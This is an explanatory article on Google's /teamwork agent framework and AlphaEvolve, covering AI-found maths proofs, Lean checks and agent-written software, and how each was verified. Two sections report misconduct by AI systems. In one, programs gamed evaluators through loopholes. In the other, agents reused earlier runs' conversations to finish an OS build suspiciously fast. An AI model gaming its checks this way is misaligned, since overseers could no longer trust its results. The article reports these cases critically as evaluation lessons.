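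Outside users still could not use Rewrite in November, though it had been promised. 雷峰网 describes Distributed Coding, Iterative Coding and a mathematical pattern called Long Proof as parts of the framework, but does not say which of them subscribers could choose or trigger.

These patterns are separate from /swarm, which has a shared message board, and from /boost, which Google offers for a single hard coding task, such as a tricky bug. /boost plans a strategy, tries and checks solutions in parallel, and combines the results.

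### Following one proof

Long Proof starts with several competing strategies and pairs each one with a falsifier. The team splits a promising strategy into sub-problems that depend on one another and holds a tournament on each. It records failed attempts and carries the record into later rounds.

The three-dimensional Hadwiger covering conjecture illustrates why a team would need these steps. It concerns convex solids, which have no dents or holes, such as a ball or a brick. It states that eight slightly smaller copies of such a solid, shifted but not turned, can always cover the original. A cube needs all eight, because no smaller copy can cover two corners at once. Mathematicians had previously lowered the number of copies known to be enough for every convex solid from 16 to 14.

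A research team has proved the conjecture with an experimental setup of agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon, 雷峰网 reported in December. Google has not called the work a standard /teamwork run, but the proof divides into parts just as Long Proof requires.

Suppose one group of agents first tries placing six smaller copies around the solid, one on each side. A falsifier that tests this on a cube would reject it, because six smaller copies cannot cover the cube's eight corners. A second group might instead turn the problem into one about light, as the actual proof does. A direction "lights" a point on the surface if a ray from that point in that direction enters the solid. Eight smaller copies can cover a solid exactly when eight directions can light its whole surface.

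The second strategy breaks down into four claims:

1. Two opposite directions light the whole surface except the outline of the solid as seen along those directions.
2. One further direction can light any stretch of the outline that is shorter than 2.
3. For solids with many flat faces that closely approximate the original, the outline is shorter than 12 on average over all viewing directions.
4. The original solid therefore also has a viewing direction with an outline shorter than 12.

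The team can then cut that outline into six stretches, each shorter than 2. Six directions light the stretches and the two opposite directions light the rest, for a total of eight directions.

Different agents could work on these claims, but they would have to measure length the same way, because the numbers 2 and 12 depend on it. An attempt at the second claim that used centimetres would fail on a small bead, because the bead's whole outline might be shorter than 2 centimetres and no single direction can light a whole outline. The proof instead sets the unit separately for each direction, so that the longest straight line that fits inside the solid in that direction has length 2. If the winner of the tournament on the second claim introduced this unit, the agents on the third claim would have to use it too.

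The third claim also needs an exception. In the new unit, each edge of a cube has length 2. A cube seen at an angle has an outline of six edges, so the outline's length is exactly 12, and six equal stretches would each be exactly 2 long, not shorter as the claim requires. A program that measured outlines would find this counterexample quickly. The actual proof handles cubes and other boxes, including slanted ones, separately by placing the eight copies directly. For every other solid, the average is below 12.

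The fourth claim is harder to test by example. As the flat-faced approximations get closer to a curved or rough solid, their outlines can become increasingly jagged, so the lengths may not approach the length of the real outline. A proof in ordinary language could easily skip over this, and tests on a few familiar solids would probably not reveal the gap. The actual proof finds one direction in which the approximations' outlines keep coming in below 12 by a fixed margin, then shows that the real outline must be at least that far below 12 too. The research team also translated the whole argument into Lean, which would have rejected a proof with a missing step.

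Later agents would learn about the bead and the cube from the record of failures, but Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) point out in *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting* that advice in a prompt does not stop later candidates from repeating an error. They built an AlphaEvolve-style search that turns failures into enforced restrictions. When a candidate breaks one, the system rejects the candidate, repairs it, or goes back to an earlier version.

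Jha and colleagues tested this by moving two functions of a particle-physics simulator from ordinary processors to graphics chips. With the new feedback, the share of candidates that passed the required correctness checks rose from 55% to 90%. Two functions are a small sample, and translating code is quite different from proving a theorem, but the result suggests that a team's record of failures will be much more useful if the framework enforces it.

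### What each falsifier can miss

The four kinds of falsifier that Google gives as examples catch different mistakes.

| Falsifier | What it rejects | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Code that gives a wrong output in a test | Errors in cases that no test covers |
| Simulator | An answer that fails in the simulated system | An answer that works only because the simulator is wrong |
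| Lean | A proof with a step that does not follow | A proof of something other than the intended claim |
| Hardware counters | Code that runs too slowly | Fast code that gives wrong results |

A team may need more than one check. The physicists want the same results in half the time, so they need tests for the results and hardware counters for the speed. With only one of these checks, a program could pass despite being too slow or giving wrong results.

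Lean is the strictest of the four because it checks a proof that covers every case of the statement. Using a team of agents does not make it stricter. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, explains that agents can plan, search for a proof and repair it, but only the proof checker determines whether the formal proof is valid.

The statement in Lean may still differ from the intended one. In issue *No. 036* of a newsletter about AI in science, Torres (2026) points to a gap between the theorem stated in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication and its Lean version. For the covering problem, a person would need to check that the Lean statement applies to every convex solid, not only, say, those with smooth surfaces.

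### When agents can only review one another

The wheat question has no obvious falsifier. A team might build one for part of it, for example by searching published DNA sequences for a gene that the hardy variety has and its relatives lack. The search could rule out some explanations, but finding such a gene would not show that it keeps the plant alive. For the rest of the question, agents could only read one another's arguments, as they do in AI co-scientist.

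Several reviewers are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one error in five. Together they will miss only one error in 25 if their misses are unrelated, but still one in five if they miss the same errors.

Agents that run on the same model are probably closer to the second case. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that debate among agents adds little independence and can turn a wrong answer into a confident consensus. Torres reports a similar experience from Yue Shen, whose team entered a protein-design competition using agents as coordinator, executor and reviewer. The separate reviewer helped but could not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

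Separate roles still have some value, because a Critic told to break a proof will probably look harder for a counterexample than the agent that wrote the proof. But if the Critic finds none, that is much weaker evidence that the proof is correct than Lean accepting it.

### The three methods side by side

Much of Long Proof has a counterpart in the older systems.

| Step | AlphaEvolve | AI co-scientist | /teamwork with Long Proof |
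|---|---|---|---|
| What competes | Whole programs | Whole hypotheses | Strategies, then attempts at each sub-problem |
| What decides | A score from the evaluator | A model's choice between two hypotheses | A falsifier where one exists, otherwise agents' reviews |
| What later attempts build on | Earlier programs and their scores | Leading hypotheses and recurring criticisms | Solved sub-problems and the record of failures |
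| Where the check comes from | The user | The system, guided by the user's goal | The user, the system or both |

/teamwork uses a falsifier to throw out bad attempts, which resembles AlphaEvolve's selection. Its tournaments resemble AI co-scientist's, but a counterexample can end a match that a debate might have left open. Its record of failures serves a similar purpose to the summary of common criticisms from AI co-scientist's Meta-review agent.

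Splitting the problem also makes Lean's yes-or-no results more useful than they would be to AlphaEvolve. If a team divides a proof into forty smaller claims, it gets a result for each one, and Lean's error messages can show where an attempt failed. The weak point is the division, since all forty claims can be correct without together implying the theorem. The team must therefore also check the step that joins them.

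The biggest difference from AlphaEvolve is that /teamwork can choose or build its own checks. AlphaEvolve Skills can help a user write an evaluator, but AlphaEvolve cannot start its search without one. For the operating system, Google gave the agents one prompt and no further guidance, so they had to work out how to test most of what they built.

This lets people use /teamwork if they can describe a good answer but can't write a program to recognise one. It also means one misunderstanding can end up in both the answer and the test. If the agents took "the same results" to mean the same final temperature, a simulation with the wrong pressures could pass every test they wrote. The physicists' best chance to catch this is in the brief, where they can ask for a comparison of pressures before the Orchestrator starts work.

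## Results in mathematics, checked by calculation, by Lean or by experts

AlphaEvolve's best-known results in mathematics are constructions, which anyone can check by calculation without knowing how the system found them. One is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight.Treating a 4×4 matrix as four 2×2 blocks and using his method both on the blocks and within them takes 7 × 7 = 49. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a method for matrices of complex numbers that takes 48.

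Each of the 48 steps multiplies a combination of entries from one matrix by a combination from the other, and the method then adds the products in fixed proportions to get the answer. A computer can check this with ordinary algebra by expanding the expressions and comparing 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones. If they match, the method works for every pair of matrices. It saves only one multiplication, but the saving grows when programs apply the method repeatedly to larger matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

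The other famous construction is an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere of the same size in 11-dimensional space. The two-dimensional equivalent is six coins around a seventh. If each sphere has radius 1, the outer centres must be exactly 2 from the centre of the central sphere and at least 2 from one another. Pythagoras's theorem gives these distances, with eleven squares to add instead of two. A computer can check all 175,528 pairs of outer spheres in moments.

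AlphaEvolve's record of 593 spheres has since been beaten. AI Engineer's *Einstein Arena* (2026) summarises a talk by James Zou of Together AI about an online arena where anyone's agents can work on open problems and download one another's solutions. The record had stood at 582 for about 40 years before researchers reached 592 in 2022 and AlphaEvolve added one more. Agents in the arena reached 604 within a few days. Like the circle packings, these constructions do not rule out better ones, so 605 spheres or 47 multiplications may still be possible.

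Other AlphaEvolve records were beaten sooner. Georgiev and colleagues noted that by November 2025, further work had improved on some of the results in the May white paper.

### The study of 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues give a fuller account of AlphaEvolve because they reported every problem they tried, including the failures. The system matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems, improved on it in several, and fell short on others. Some of the problems already had answers proven to be the best possible, so the system could only match them. The researchers think that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.

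Their work on Kakeya sets shows both how small an improvement can be and how much the checking can vary. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. The researchers worked in spaces where each coordinate takes only p values, for a prime number p, and arithmetic wraps around. In three dimensions with p = 5, the space has 125 points and AlphaEvolve's set uses 53 of them. For every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, the size is at most:

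p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

The best earlier formula had the same first two terms, followed by an unspecified term that grows no faster than p. AlphaEvolve replaced that last term with a smaller, exact expression.

Deep Think proved formulas for the sizes of such sets, and the researchers compared these with the sizes they had computed for several primes. AlphaProof then translated one proof for the three-dimensional case into Lean. Neither check was possible in four dimensions, because Deep Think's proof relied on elliptic curves, which were too difficult for AlphaProof, and gave no exact formula to compare with computed sizes. The researchers checked that proof and the five-dimensional one by hand.

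Getting the most out of the search also required human judgement. On the related problem of Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve's first three-dimensional construction was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse. The researchers simplified it by hand and found a better one, which became the basis of a separate paper by Terence Tao, one of the team. In a two-dimensional version, AlphaEvolve fell well short of the best known construction until the researchers told it what size was possible, which it then matched. Experts in a problem always got much better results than other users.

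### Programs that exploited the evaluator

Some programs in the study scored well by exploiting loopholes, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". One loophole arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator tested it only at selected points. Suppose a function must never be negative and the evaluator checks only whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) would pass because it equals 1 at every whole number, although it drops to −1 halfway between them. Programs also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models in some experiments.

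A separate, exact check of the finished object catches this kind of cheating. If a program exploited rounding errors to fit in a 594th sphere, calculating the distances exactly would show that the arrangement was invalid. The danger is greater when nobody can check the object more strictly than the evaluator did.

An evaluator without loopholes can still guide the search badly. One problem in the study asks for cylinders that all touch one another. If the score counts only the cylinders that touch, a pair that nearly touches scores no higher than a pair that is far apart. The researchers got better results in less time with a score based on the distances between cylinders. They also found that searches sometimes drifted towards trivial solutions, which a well-designed evaluator has to discourage.

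### The seven results of August 2026

/teamwork can also produce general proofs, which are harder to check than constructions. On 31 August, Google (2026) made its most prominent claim of this kind, crediting Teamwork and Gemini 3.7 Flash with solving seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The announcement named four of them.

*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that became the Long Proof pattern. It presents five new results and two case studies, which include the four that Google named. The researchers did this work with Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, and used Gemini 3.7 Flash in a benchmark test, so the announcement gives the wrong impression of which model found the proofs.

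The five new results answer technical questions from earlier papers:

- **Coresets.** A coreset is a small weighted sample that stands in for a large set of points. For every flat surface of a given dimension, it must give almost the same total distance as the full set. Woodruff and Taisuke Yasuda had earlier proved that a certain sampling method produces good coresets. The new proof shows that the same method needs far fewer points than they had established.
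- **Sparse least squares.** The task is to predict a quantity from as few measurements as possible, such as crop yield from 10 soil readings out of thousands. Fast methods may need about κ times as many readings as the best solution, where κ tends to be large when readings nearly duplicate one another. The new proof shows that no fast method can replace κ with a lower power, such as its square root. It depends on a version of the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis, an unproved assumption about how hard it is to find isolated groups in a network.
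- **Embeddings.** Some search systems represent a document by many vectors, or lists of numbers, while others use only one. The new proof shows that a single vector must be enormously long to give nearly the same search scores as many.
- **Quantization.** This means rounding the numbers in a vector so that it takes less memory. An earlier method needed a second stage to correct the errors of the first. The new method gets the same rate of improvement from a single stage, in which each extra bit per number cuts the limit on the average squared error to a quarter.
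- **Prefix sums.** These are running totals, so the list 3, 1, 4 becomes 3, 4, 8. Some methods for estimating ranks in data streams or publishing private counts split this calculation into two matrices. The new proof shows that no split can cost much less than the best one known.

The formulas below leave out constants, and for coresets also logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Known before | New result |
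|---|---|---|
| Coresets: sample size for dimension k, error ε and distances raised to the power p | k^(p/2) / ε^p | k^(p/2) / ε² |
| Sparse least squares: readings a fast method needs when the best solution uses k | k × κ is enough | k × κ^(1−γ) is not enough, for any fixed γ above 0 and up to 1, under the hypothesis |
| Embeddings: vector length needed to replace m vectors with error ε | Between (ε²m)^(1/ε) and m^(1/ε²) | At least m^(1/ε^(2−2δ)), for any fixed δ between 0 and 1 |
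| Quantization: squared error with b bits for each of d numbers | 1/(d × 4^b) in two stages | 1/(d × 4^b) in one stage |
| Prefix sums: cost for n numbers | At most (log n)^1.5 | At least (log n / log log n)^1.5 |

With p = 4 and an error of 10%, the old coreset formula includes a factor of 10,000 and the new one a factor of 100. The quantization result also lowers the constant in the error limit by a factor of about 5.9, which the table does not show. The results on embeddings and prefix sums each nearly close the gap between the upper and lower limits.

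WATTBA's *Google laat AI-agentteams een wiskundig vermoeden uit 2013 helpen bewijzen* (2026), a Dutch news report, says that human experts approved six of the seven results and that Lean checked the other. For sparse least squares, the experts included the paper's own authors, who are well qualified to judge the proof but not independent. *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares* (2026) states that a fully automated Gemini system first obtained the proof, and that the authors then verified and edited it.

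The agents' own reviews give weaker assurance. Lin and colleagues write that a falsifier may find nothing wrong because its tests were weak.

### Knuth's cycles

The two case studies fit Google's headline less well. One is about a puzzle by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. It uses an m × m × m grid of points in which stepping off one side leads to the opposite side. Three arrows leave each point, one along each axis. Knuth asked whether the arrows can always be split into three loops that each visit every point exactly once. With m = 4, there are 64 points and 192 arrows, so each loop would use 64 arrows.

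The answer was known to be yes months before Google's announcement. Anthropic's model Claude found a construction for odd m, and Knuth published a proof of it at the end of February 2026. The even case followed in early March. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had produced a construction for even m and that GPT-5.4 Pro then helped prove it.

That construction was intricate, but a later search by several agents found a much simpler one. A computer confirmed the simpler construction for even m up to 2,000, where the grid has eight billion points, but the check doesn't cover larger even numbers. Google's system wrote a 46-page proof draft for this construction and a 75-page draft for another simple one. These were new proofs for a question that other companies' models had already helped to settle.

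Google says that Lean verified the Knuth result and mentions proofs of more than 40 pages, but does not say which construction Lean checked. Lin and colleagues call both documents drafts and do not mention a Lean check of either. *LEAP* (2026), a paper on another Google system, reports a Lean proof of what it calls a critical subproblem of the even case. That system started from a language model's reconstruction of a known proof.

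*Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (2026), first posted in May, gives a separate Lean proof of the even case. It covers every even m from 4 upwards as part of a more general result. The answer to Knuth's question is therefore secure, whichever proof Google meant.

### The Erdős unit-distance problem

The other case study is a rediscovery. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but arranging them as two unit equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n, staying below n^(1+δ) for any positive δ once n is large enough.

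An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in 2026, and a group of mathematicians simplified and verified the argument. Lin and colleagues then gave the problem to their system, which had no internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution.

This suggests that the system can work out a deep and unfamiliar argument. But whoever sets up such a run already knows that the conjecture is false, while someone solving an open problem must also choose whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. The problem was also no longer open. Google's "seven open problems" were five new results, new proofs for a question already settled, and one rediscovery.

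### The Courtade–Kumar conjecture

The mathematical results in Google's November post were larger. The main one was a proof of a 2013 conjecture by Thomas Courtade and Gowtham Kumar. Suppose noise flips each bit of a random string of ones and zeros with probability p, and someone who sees only the noisy copy wants to answer a yes-or-no question about the original. The conjecture states that the noisy copy gives no more information about the answer to any such question than it gives about the value of a single bit of the original.

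In symbols, if X is the original string, Y is the noisy copy and g is the question, then:

I(g(X); Y) ≤ 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The left side measures, in bits, how much information the noisy copy gives about the answer. If noise flips one bit in ten, the limit is 0.531. Asking for the first bit reaches that limit. Asking whether at least two of the first three bits are ones gives only 0.457, even though the answer depends on more of the string.

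Courtade and Kumar had confirmed their conjecture by computer for strings of up to seven bits. *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (Chen, Gohari and colleagues, 2026) proved it for every length. The team came from Google, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the University of Southern California and Carnegie Mellon University.

Their proof is meant to show that, as the noise increases, uncertainty about the answer grows at least as fast as it does for a single bit. It divides all strings of n bits into two halves by the value of one bit, assumes a lower bound on the growth rate for the shorter strings in each half, and calculates what joining the halves adds. If one inequality holds, the bound for n − 1 bits also holds for n bits, and therefore for every length.

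The researchers in Hong Kong had already developed this approach. They had also proposed, but not proved, an inequality that would settle the conjecture for balanced questions, to which yes and no are equally likely. The new paper proves the inequality and adds a second function for unbalanced questions.

The inequality could involve as many as 14 unknowns if tackled directly. The team instead proved simpler lower limits with pen-and-paper-style arguments and used a computer for the remaining regions, with interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges of numbers. If x lies between 1 and 1.1, for example, then x² lies between 1 and 1.21, so one calculation covers every value in the range. This leaves none of the gaps between test points that AlphaEvolve's programs exploited.

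According to WATTBA, Google says that Gemini 4 Argon and earlier Gemini models did most of the calculations and checks. The full proof, including the numerical computation, is 50 million lines of Lean. A year earlier, according to Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaProof could formalise a proof about Kakeya sets only if the proof was simple enough and Lean's mathematical library already covered every step.

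Other groups besides Google's team also proved the conjecture. Vu Khac Ky and Tuan Tran had a quite different proof, and they and Google's team agreed to post their proofs at the same time. Mahdavifar and Beirami posted another, for which generative AI wrote detailed derivations under their direction. *On the most informative Boolean function under noise* (2026) dates these three preprints to 21 and 22 September, and its own authors had a proof by 17 September. OpenAI released two more on 6 October.

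Many proofs appeared within a few weeks, so /teamwork was not the only way to solve the problem. The result is still good evidence that a team of people and agents can turn a very long argument into a complete Lean proof.

### The Weil conjectures

Google also reported that /teamwork with Gemini 4 Argon had formalised the Weil conjectures without human help, in about 1.8 million lines of Lean. These conjectures describe how many solutions certain equations have in finite number systems. Pierre Deligne completed their proof in 1974, so the reported work translated a difficult existing proof into a form that a computer can check.

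Other laboratories' agents did similar work that autumn. In September, Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) puts the formalisation at about fourteen million lines of Lean. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) followed in October.

### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks each proof against the exact statement it is supposed to prove. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's basic rules and whatever assumptions the proof uses. To trust the Courtade–Kumar result, someone has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but not all 50 million lines of the proof.

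Definitions in Lean can differ from what a mathematician would expect, so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something else. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 when Lean subtracts natural numbers, because they include no negatives. A statement can also be true only because its conditions contradict each other. Under contradictory conditions, such as a requirement that m be both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

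A statement can also be too narrow. A Lean version of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture that covered only balanced questions would pass the same check but leave out much of the conjecture.

A Lean proof can also rest on unproved assumptions, because its author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved, which mathematicians could state in this way and use to formalise results that depend on it. Lean warns about "sorry" and can list the assumptions behind any theorem, so these gaps are easy to find. The list also shows which parts of a proof rely on something other than Lean's standard rules. For example, the Lean proof of Knuth's even case in *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* relies on 14 separate finite checks for grids of sides 6 and 8.

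*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a paper written largely by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, shows how an author can report the way results were produced and checked. Agents found the proofs, wrote the Lean version and reviewed one another's work. The author lists the earlier results that the Lean proofs assume and explains where the formal statements differ from the text. The author also personally read the full main text and checked the main Lean definitions and statements.

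Lean cannot determine whether a result is new. It checks a proof of the Weil conjectures the same way as a proof of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, and only someone who knows the literature can tell that the Weil conjectures had already been proved by 1974. For Knuth's cycles, the Lean check that Google reported would confirm the answer, but readers would still need Knuth's notes to learn who found it first.

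## Results in software and hardware, checked by running them

Engineers usually check a large program by running it rather than proving it correct, and they compare its output, speed or cost with those of the program it replaces. A claim such as "23% faster" therefore depends on which baseline they chose and who measured the speed.

### AlphaEvolve's work inside Google

AlphaEvolve's most valuable engineering result may be a rule a few lines long. Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, has to fit jobs that need different amounts of processing power and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, it can take no more jobs and the idle processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a function that scores each machine for a waiting job. If the job would take a share c of the machine's free processors and a share m of its free memory,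 then:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg ranks machines with higher scores first. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free, m is 0.125 and the score is −4.875. The job goes to the first machine, which will still have room for another job of the same kind, and the second stays free for jobs that need more memory.

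The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tried the rule on more recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google rolled it out to all its data centres. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources compared with the old one. Google did all the measuring, but on real machines running real jobs, where a flaw in the simulator would probably have shown up.

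The second result concerns kernels, small routines that run on an AI chip. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs. The kernel for multiplying large matrices cuts them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve evolved a new rule, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half for testing. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on TPUs, on average, than with the engineers' rule.

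Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%, which suggests that this kernel had accounted for about a twentieth of it. That 1% is a better guide to what Google saved than the speedup of the kernel itself.

AlphaEvolve also made a GPU version of FlashAttention 32% faster for one important configuration. Language models use this routine to relate the words in a text to one another. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimised. Novikov and colleagues compared the old and new outputs on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input. Few of the other results in this section were checked beyond testing.

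The chip result was more modest. AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the design of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU to remove unnecessary bits, and TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. Google put the change into an upcoming chip. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the software that turns such designs into physical layouts independently found the same saving, though at a later stage than AlphaEvolve.

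Google's later account of AlphaEvolve describes a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit design that went into its next generation of TPUs. If this is the same circuit as in the earlier account, the later description is generous. Google also says the system took two days to find better cache replacement policies, which decide what to delete from a small, fast memory when it is full. This work had previously taken people months. Without a figure for how much better the new policies are, the claim is mainly that AlphaEvolve saved engineers time.

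### An operating system from one prompt

In May 2026, the engineers who built the first version of /teamwork gave it a much larger job: writing an operating system that could run FreeDoom, a free set of levels and artwork for the engine of the 1993 shooting game *Doom*. The agents had to write everything from memory management to the keyboard driver. Google reports that 93 subagents, which are agents started by the main one, made 15,314 calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The calls would have cost $916.92 at list prices.

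The run's 2.6 billion tokens cost about 35 cents per million on average, so most of them were probably text reread from a cache, which is cheap. MCP Directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026) takes the 12-hour running time from a Google tweet. Over that time, the team of agents made a call roughly every three seconds.

The price appears to cover only the successful run, not earlier attempts or the work of writing thousands of lines of instructions for the agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed at the same task, so a good part of the success is due to the new model.

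Google's engineers checked the operating system by playing *Doom* on it. This shows that many parts worked together, but the game is an undemanding test. The system cannot do floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for a computer to handle fractions, and *Doom* would not have revealed this because its engine calculates with whole numbers. The system also lacks complex multithreading, hardware acceleration and sandboxing, which keeps a faulty or malicious program away from the rest of the machine. Google conceded that experienced developers would write better code.

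The same arrangement of agents also reproduced a small version of AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. The agents wrote the training code, trained a network on TPUs for a 9×9 board, and built an application for playing against it. Google called the result "light" and "playable" but gave no measure of how well it played. It described the agents' other projects, including a photo editor and a messaging app, as usable starting points that fell short of commercial products in scale and security.

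### The build that finished too quickly

The first time the agents got the operating system to build from end to end, they did it suspiciously fast. Google's engineers found that the agents had been reading conversations from earlier runs, which the engineers had forgotten to clear.

Google wanted to know whether a team of agents could write an operating system from scratch. The code built successfully, but that could not settle the question if the team already had most of the answers. Better tests of the operating system would not have revealed copying, since a good copy passes every test that the original passes, but the time the work took gave a clue.

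Google added safeguards against cheating and started a new run, which produced the system it published. One safeguard, the Auditor, searched for stored answers and empty functions. That search could miss code copied from an earlier run, because such code can be complete and genuine, so keeping old records out of the agents' reach is the more important defence.

A model can also reproduce code from its training data. Google raised this problem, noting that simple operating systems are widely available online and are a common project for computer science students. Deleting files does not prevent this, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how a team would do on a system that nobody has built before.

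### A processor simulator and two open-source libraries

The August results had better baselines. Google reported that a Teamwork run with Gemini 3.7 Flash built a simulator of a RISC-V processor from scratch. RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions. The simulated processor works out of order, so it can start later instructions while an earlier one waits for data. The simulator has to reproduce a program's results and predict how many clock cycles the processor would take to run it.

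Chip engineers check a processor's cycle-by-cycle state separately from whether it behaves correctly. For BOOM, an open-source processor, FireSim's *Spike Co-simulation with BOOM designs* describes one tool that records the state at each cycle and another, Spike, that checks the behavior. Google's simulator booted xv6, a small teaching operating system, to the point where a user can type commands. This is good evidence that the simulator handles instructions correctly, because one wrong result early on can stop an operating system from starting.

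Google reported a timing error of 0.71% for the simulator against "hardware ground truth". The agents could not adjust this reference to suit their simulator, which makes it a better check than tests they wrote themselves. But errors can cancel out in a total, so a simulator that made memory too slow and arithmetic too fast could be close on one program and far off on another.

Teamwork also produced changes to two open-source libraries, and the projects accepted them. In Eigen, a widely used C++ library for matrix calculations, the changes sped up certain operations by using instructions that process several numbers at once. ParlayHash is a hash table, a structure for storing and finding data, that many processor threads can use at once. Google says the new version adds entries twice as fast and uses 25% less memory, but gives no figure for lookups, which many programs perform far more often.

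Maintainers outside the team that ran the agents had to decide whether to accept this code into their libraries. They also consider whether code is readable and whether they will be able to fix it later, which speed tests don't measure. Acceptance at Eigen is not fully independent of Google, since Google engineers have long been among its most active maintainers, but even they have to maintain the code afterwards.

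### Two rewrites in Rust

The two largest results, both from November, were translations of C++ into Rust made using the Rewrite pattern with Gemini 4 Argon. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in C and C++ programs.

Zircon is the kernel of Google's Fuchsia operating system, the core part that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. A quarter of Zircon was already in Rust, and KIberblick reports that the agents translated the rest in two weeks, producing about 800,000 lines of Rust. The new kernel passes all of Zircon's unit tests, each of which checks a small part of the code, and it starts on ARM hardware.

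When Kavukcuoglu introduced Argon in September, the figure of more than 800,000 lines referred to the C and C++ code that the agents were translating, but KIberblick uses it for the Rust they produced. The two could be about the same length, but the figure doesn't show whether the translation made the kernel shorter or longer.

Starting up on real hardware is a demanding test for a kernel, and Google's engineers had written the unit tests for the original code. Neither check shows how the kernel behaves after a month of heavy use or on the other processor types Zircon supports. Google did not treat the tests as sufficient. According to SecurityLab's *Google родил терминатора для переписывания легаси* (2026), a Russian report on the Argon launch, Google said that such code goes through automated and manual checks, emulation and ordinary code review before it reaches production.

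The other rewrite was of libgav1, the video decoder, and came to about 170,000 lines of Rust. The first translation ran four times slower than the original. After the agents received a speed target, they produced a final version that was 20–30% faster than the original.

The original tests did not check speed. They would have passed a decoder that took 40 seconds to decode a 10-second clip, which is too slow for watching video.

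Google had announced a different libgav1 result in September. SecurityLab reports that an agent started from an existing Rust version and replaced 32,000 lines of code written for instructions that process several numbers at once. It repeatedly ran speed tests, studied the compiler's output, and looked for safe Rust that the compiler could turn into equally fast instructions. The new version was 2.7 times as fast as the earlier Rust version and close to the speed of the optimised C++ one. The November gain of 20–30% sounds smaller but is more impressive, because it was measured against the original decoder.

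### What the tests miss

A test suite checks the behaviour that the people who wrote it thought of. People who write a program and its tests together also learn things about the code that they never put in a test. A team of agents that receives only the code and the tests can lose that knowledge without failing any test.

Tests can easily miss security flaws because attackers look for inputs that nobody tested. A decoder may produce perfect pictures from every valid video in its test suite and still mishandle a file that someone has damaged on purpose. If such a file makes the decoder read past the end of a list, ordinary Rust code stops instead of reading whatever lies beyond it. The crash is still a fault, but it is usually less serious than giving an attacker control of the device.

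That protection has limits. Programmers can mark parts of a Rust program as "unsafe" and take responsibility for some of the checks themselves, and a kernel needs such code to control hardware directly. A translation that kept many of the original's risky operations in unsafe blocks would compile and pass the tests but gain much less security. The compiler also doesn't check whether the program does what it is meant to do. A translated kernel could mistakenly give one program permission to read another's files without violating memory safety.

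Timing faults are also hard to test for. If two threads each add 1 to a counter at 5, and both read the 5 before either writes its answer, both write 6 and one addition is lost. Rust prevents the simplest version of this error in safe code, but threads can still carry out safe steps in the wrong order. A test might pass a thousand times before the threads run in an order that causes the fault.

Code is maintainable if people can understand it well enough to change it. At 400 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, one engineer would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to read the 800,000 lines of Rust that the agents wrote in two weeks. A large group of engineers could share the reading, and agents could help, but agents that share the translators' assumptions may miss the same mistakes.

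### The scale of the task

AlphaEvolve usually changed a small, marked part of a working system, while /teamwork built or replaced whole systems. However, /teamwork's changes to Eigen and ParlayHash were closer to AlphaEvolve's.

| Work | What changed | Baseline | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling (AlphaEvolve) | One scoring rule | The previous rule | Google, in its own data centres |
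| Gemini training (AlphaEvolve) | The rule for tile sizes | The engineers' rule | Google, on TPUs |
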